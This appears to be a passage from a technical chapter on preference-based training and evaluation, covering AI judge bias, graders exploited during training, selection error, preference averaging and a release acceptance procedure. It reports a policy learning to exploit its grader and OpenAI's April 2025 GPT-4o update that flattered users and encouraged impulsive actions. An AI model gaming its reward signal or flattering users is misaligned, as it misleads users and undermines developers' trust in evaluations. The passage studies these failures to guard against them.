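An AI judge can also have a consistent bias. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, automatic judges favoured answers that used personal information substantially more often than the users did. A standard AI judge predicted only 59.6 per cent of the users' strong preferences, compared with 72.8 per cent for a model trained on other users' choices. Human labels from the actual task are therefore a reasonable remedy.

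Calibrating the grader before training isn't enough, because the policy may later find the grader's weaknesses. In one of Ye and Benton's procedures, an expert model scored 100 new outputs every 50 training steps. If the expert's average score had fallen by a standard deviation or more since the last check, they stopped training and updated the grader. They did this because a policy that has learned to exploit a grader is hard to repair. Runs with identical data but different random seeds started getting worse at different times, so a stopping point from one run may be too late for the next. The grader's scores could also remain positively correlated with the expert's while the policy got worse.

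### The best of many noisy candidates

Suppose the owner compares each of 20 new gaits with the original 20 times, and all of them are exactly as good as the original. Each gait wins ten comparisons on average, but the highest score among the 20 averages about 14, an apparent win rate of 70 per cent. If she picks the gait with that score and tests it again, it will probably win about half its comparisons, because its earlier lead was due to chance.

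This selection error affects any search that keeps the best of many candidates, including an evolution strategy, a prompt search and the choice of the best checkpoint from a training run. If the gaits really differ, the selected gait may still be the best of the 20, but the score used to select it is too high. The remedy is to make the choice final and then test it on comparisons that were not used in the selection.

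Researchers make the same mistake when they choose among results. In Yu's first experiments, with three random seeds, learning from comparisons seemed less sensitive to its settings than the other methods. Yu then wrote down a test in advance and ran ten seeds. The following figures show how much of the best setting's performance the worst setting kept:

| Task | Comparisons | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
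| LunarLander | 89% | 86% | 54% |
| Acrobot | 74% | 83% | 92% |

The advantage over PPO held on one task and reversed on the other, so Yu dropped the claim.

### Immediate approval and the GPT-4o update

New comparisons don't help if people at first approve of something they would later regret. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

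The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also believes the ratings probably increased the flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In live A/B tests, the small group of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on 24 April and the rollback on 28 April.

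The live test could not correct the training signal because both measured immediate approval. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. These are the company's own accounts, and they give no figures for the A/B tests or for how much each change contributed. But they show that a developer may have to withdraw a policy even after it passes a test with real users.

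OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations and promising to block releases based on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The robot's maker could ask customers to choose again after using each gait for a week. It could also measure something other than approval, such as how often customers switch the robot off.

### When users disagree

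A low rate of agreement can mean that people answer carelessly or that they want different things. Asking each person the same question more than once can show which. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates one group that prefers concise answers and another that prefers detailed ones, with each group choosing its preferred kind 85 per cent of the time. If the groups are equal in size, the concise answer gets 85 per cent of one group's votes and 15 per cent of the other's, or 50 per cent overall. The pooled votes look like indifference, although nearly everyone has a clear preference.

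When groups differ in size and strength of preference, a reward model can favour behaviour that people like less on average. Suppose 70 owners like the brisk gait slightly better, by 1 unit of return, and 30 like it much less, by 5. The average difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group chooses the brisk gait 73 per cent of the time and the second less than 1 per cent, so the brisk gait wins 51 per cent of all votes. A reward model fitted to the pooled votes rates it 0.05 higher, and more votes of the same kind don't change this.

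Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, recover the average by also recording how long each answer takes. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person's impression drifts towards the option she prefers, with random jitter on the way, and she answers when it reaches a boundary b on either side. The drift v is the difference in utility, and the probability of choosing the first option is

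1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

With b = 0.5, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. People answer faster when the difference is larger. In the example, the 30 owners who dislike the brisk gait take an average of 0.10 time units to answer, and the 70 who like it take an average of 0.23.

The method counts each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time, and averages the results. For quick answers, the weight is close to b/t − 1/b, where t is the response time. With b = 0.5, an answer after 0.05 time units gets a weight of 8, one after 0.1 gets 3, and one after 0.25 gets 0.3. Echenique and colleagues prove that the average converges to the true average preference, even if each person answers only once and anonymously. They estimate b from the response times.

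They tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between money today and a larger sum later. The target was the average of preferences estimated separately for each person. With 5,000 choices, the estimate from choices alone was already close, pointing about 6.5 degrees away from this target. Adding response times reduced the error to about 3.6 degrees.

The method assumes that all raters are equally cautious, so they share the same b. This is a serious weakness for paid labelling, because a bored rater who clicks at once gets the same weight as someone with a very strong preference. With robot videos, the response time also includes the time spent watching. Response times are easy to record, but for now they are more useful for spotting disagreement than for deciding which gait to ship.

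Averaging over customers also overlooks the option of shipping more than one gait. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes a method that learns a few representative reward functions from users with different tastes. If the maker can offer only one gait, it should at least report the win rate for each group of customers and set a minimum for every group.

### An acceptance procedure

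The maker can combine these tests before it replaces the standard gait:

1. **Write the rules first.** Define a fall, the smallest improvement worth having, the customer groups to report and the results that would lead to rejection.
2. **Repeat the training.** Train from several random seeds and report every run. In Yu's tests on Acrobot with correct labels and no critic, one run in ten failed badly, which a developer with a single run would probably have missed.
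3. **Choose one policy and freeze it.** Any later change, including a new threshold or prompt, means starting the tests again.
4. **Ask fresh raters.** They should not have supplied training labels or know which gait is new, and the program should randomise the sides. A simple majority is too low a bar, because a gait no better than the original gets one half the time. With 160 comparisons, the maker can require 91 wins. An equal gait passes this test just under 5 per cent of the time, and one with a true win rate of 60 per cent passes about 81 per cent of the time. The answers should come from many people, since one person's answers all reflect the same taste. An owner tuning her own robot can instead judge new walks on another day.
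5. **Test for rare failures.** Run the frozen gait at least 62 times without a fall if one fall cancels 20 good walks, and more often if a fall is worse. Include stairs, rugs and other places where the robot is likely to fall.
6. **Wait before the full release.** Give the gait to a small group, ask them again after a week, and let a tester's unexplained doubt delay the release until someone has looked into it.
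7. **Stop when the rules say so.** Yu had decided to extend the LunarLeft experiment only if at least 80 per cent of episodes landed and 70 per cent of those without a crash ended on the left. The policies failed the first condition, so Yu stopped at five seeds. A maker who keeps submitting new gaits until one passes has a similar decision to make. After five attempts with gaits no better than the original, the chance that at least one passes step 4 is about 23 per cent. Planning for five attempts therefore means using new raters each time and allowing each attempt only a 1 per cent chance of false approval.
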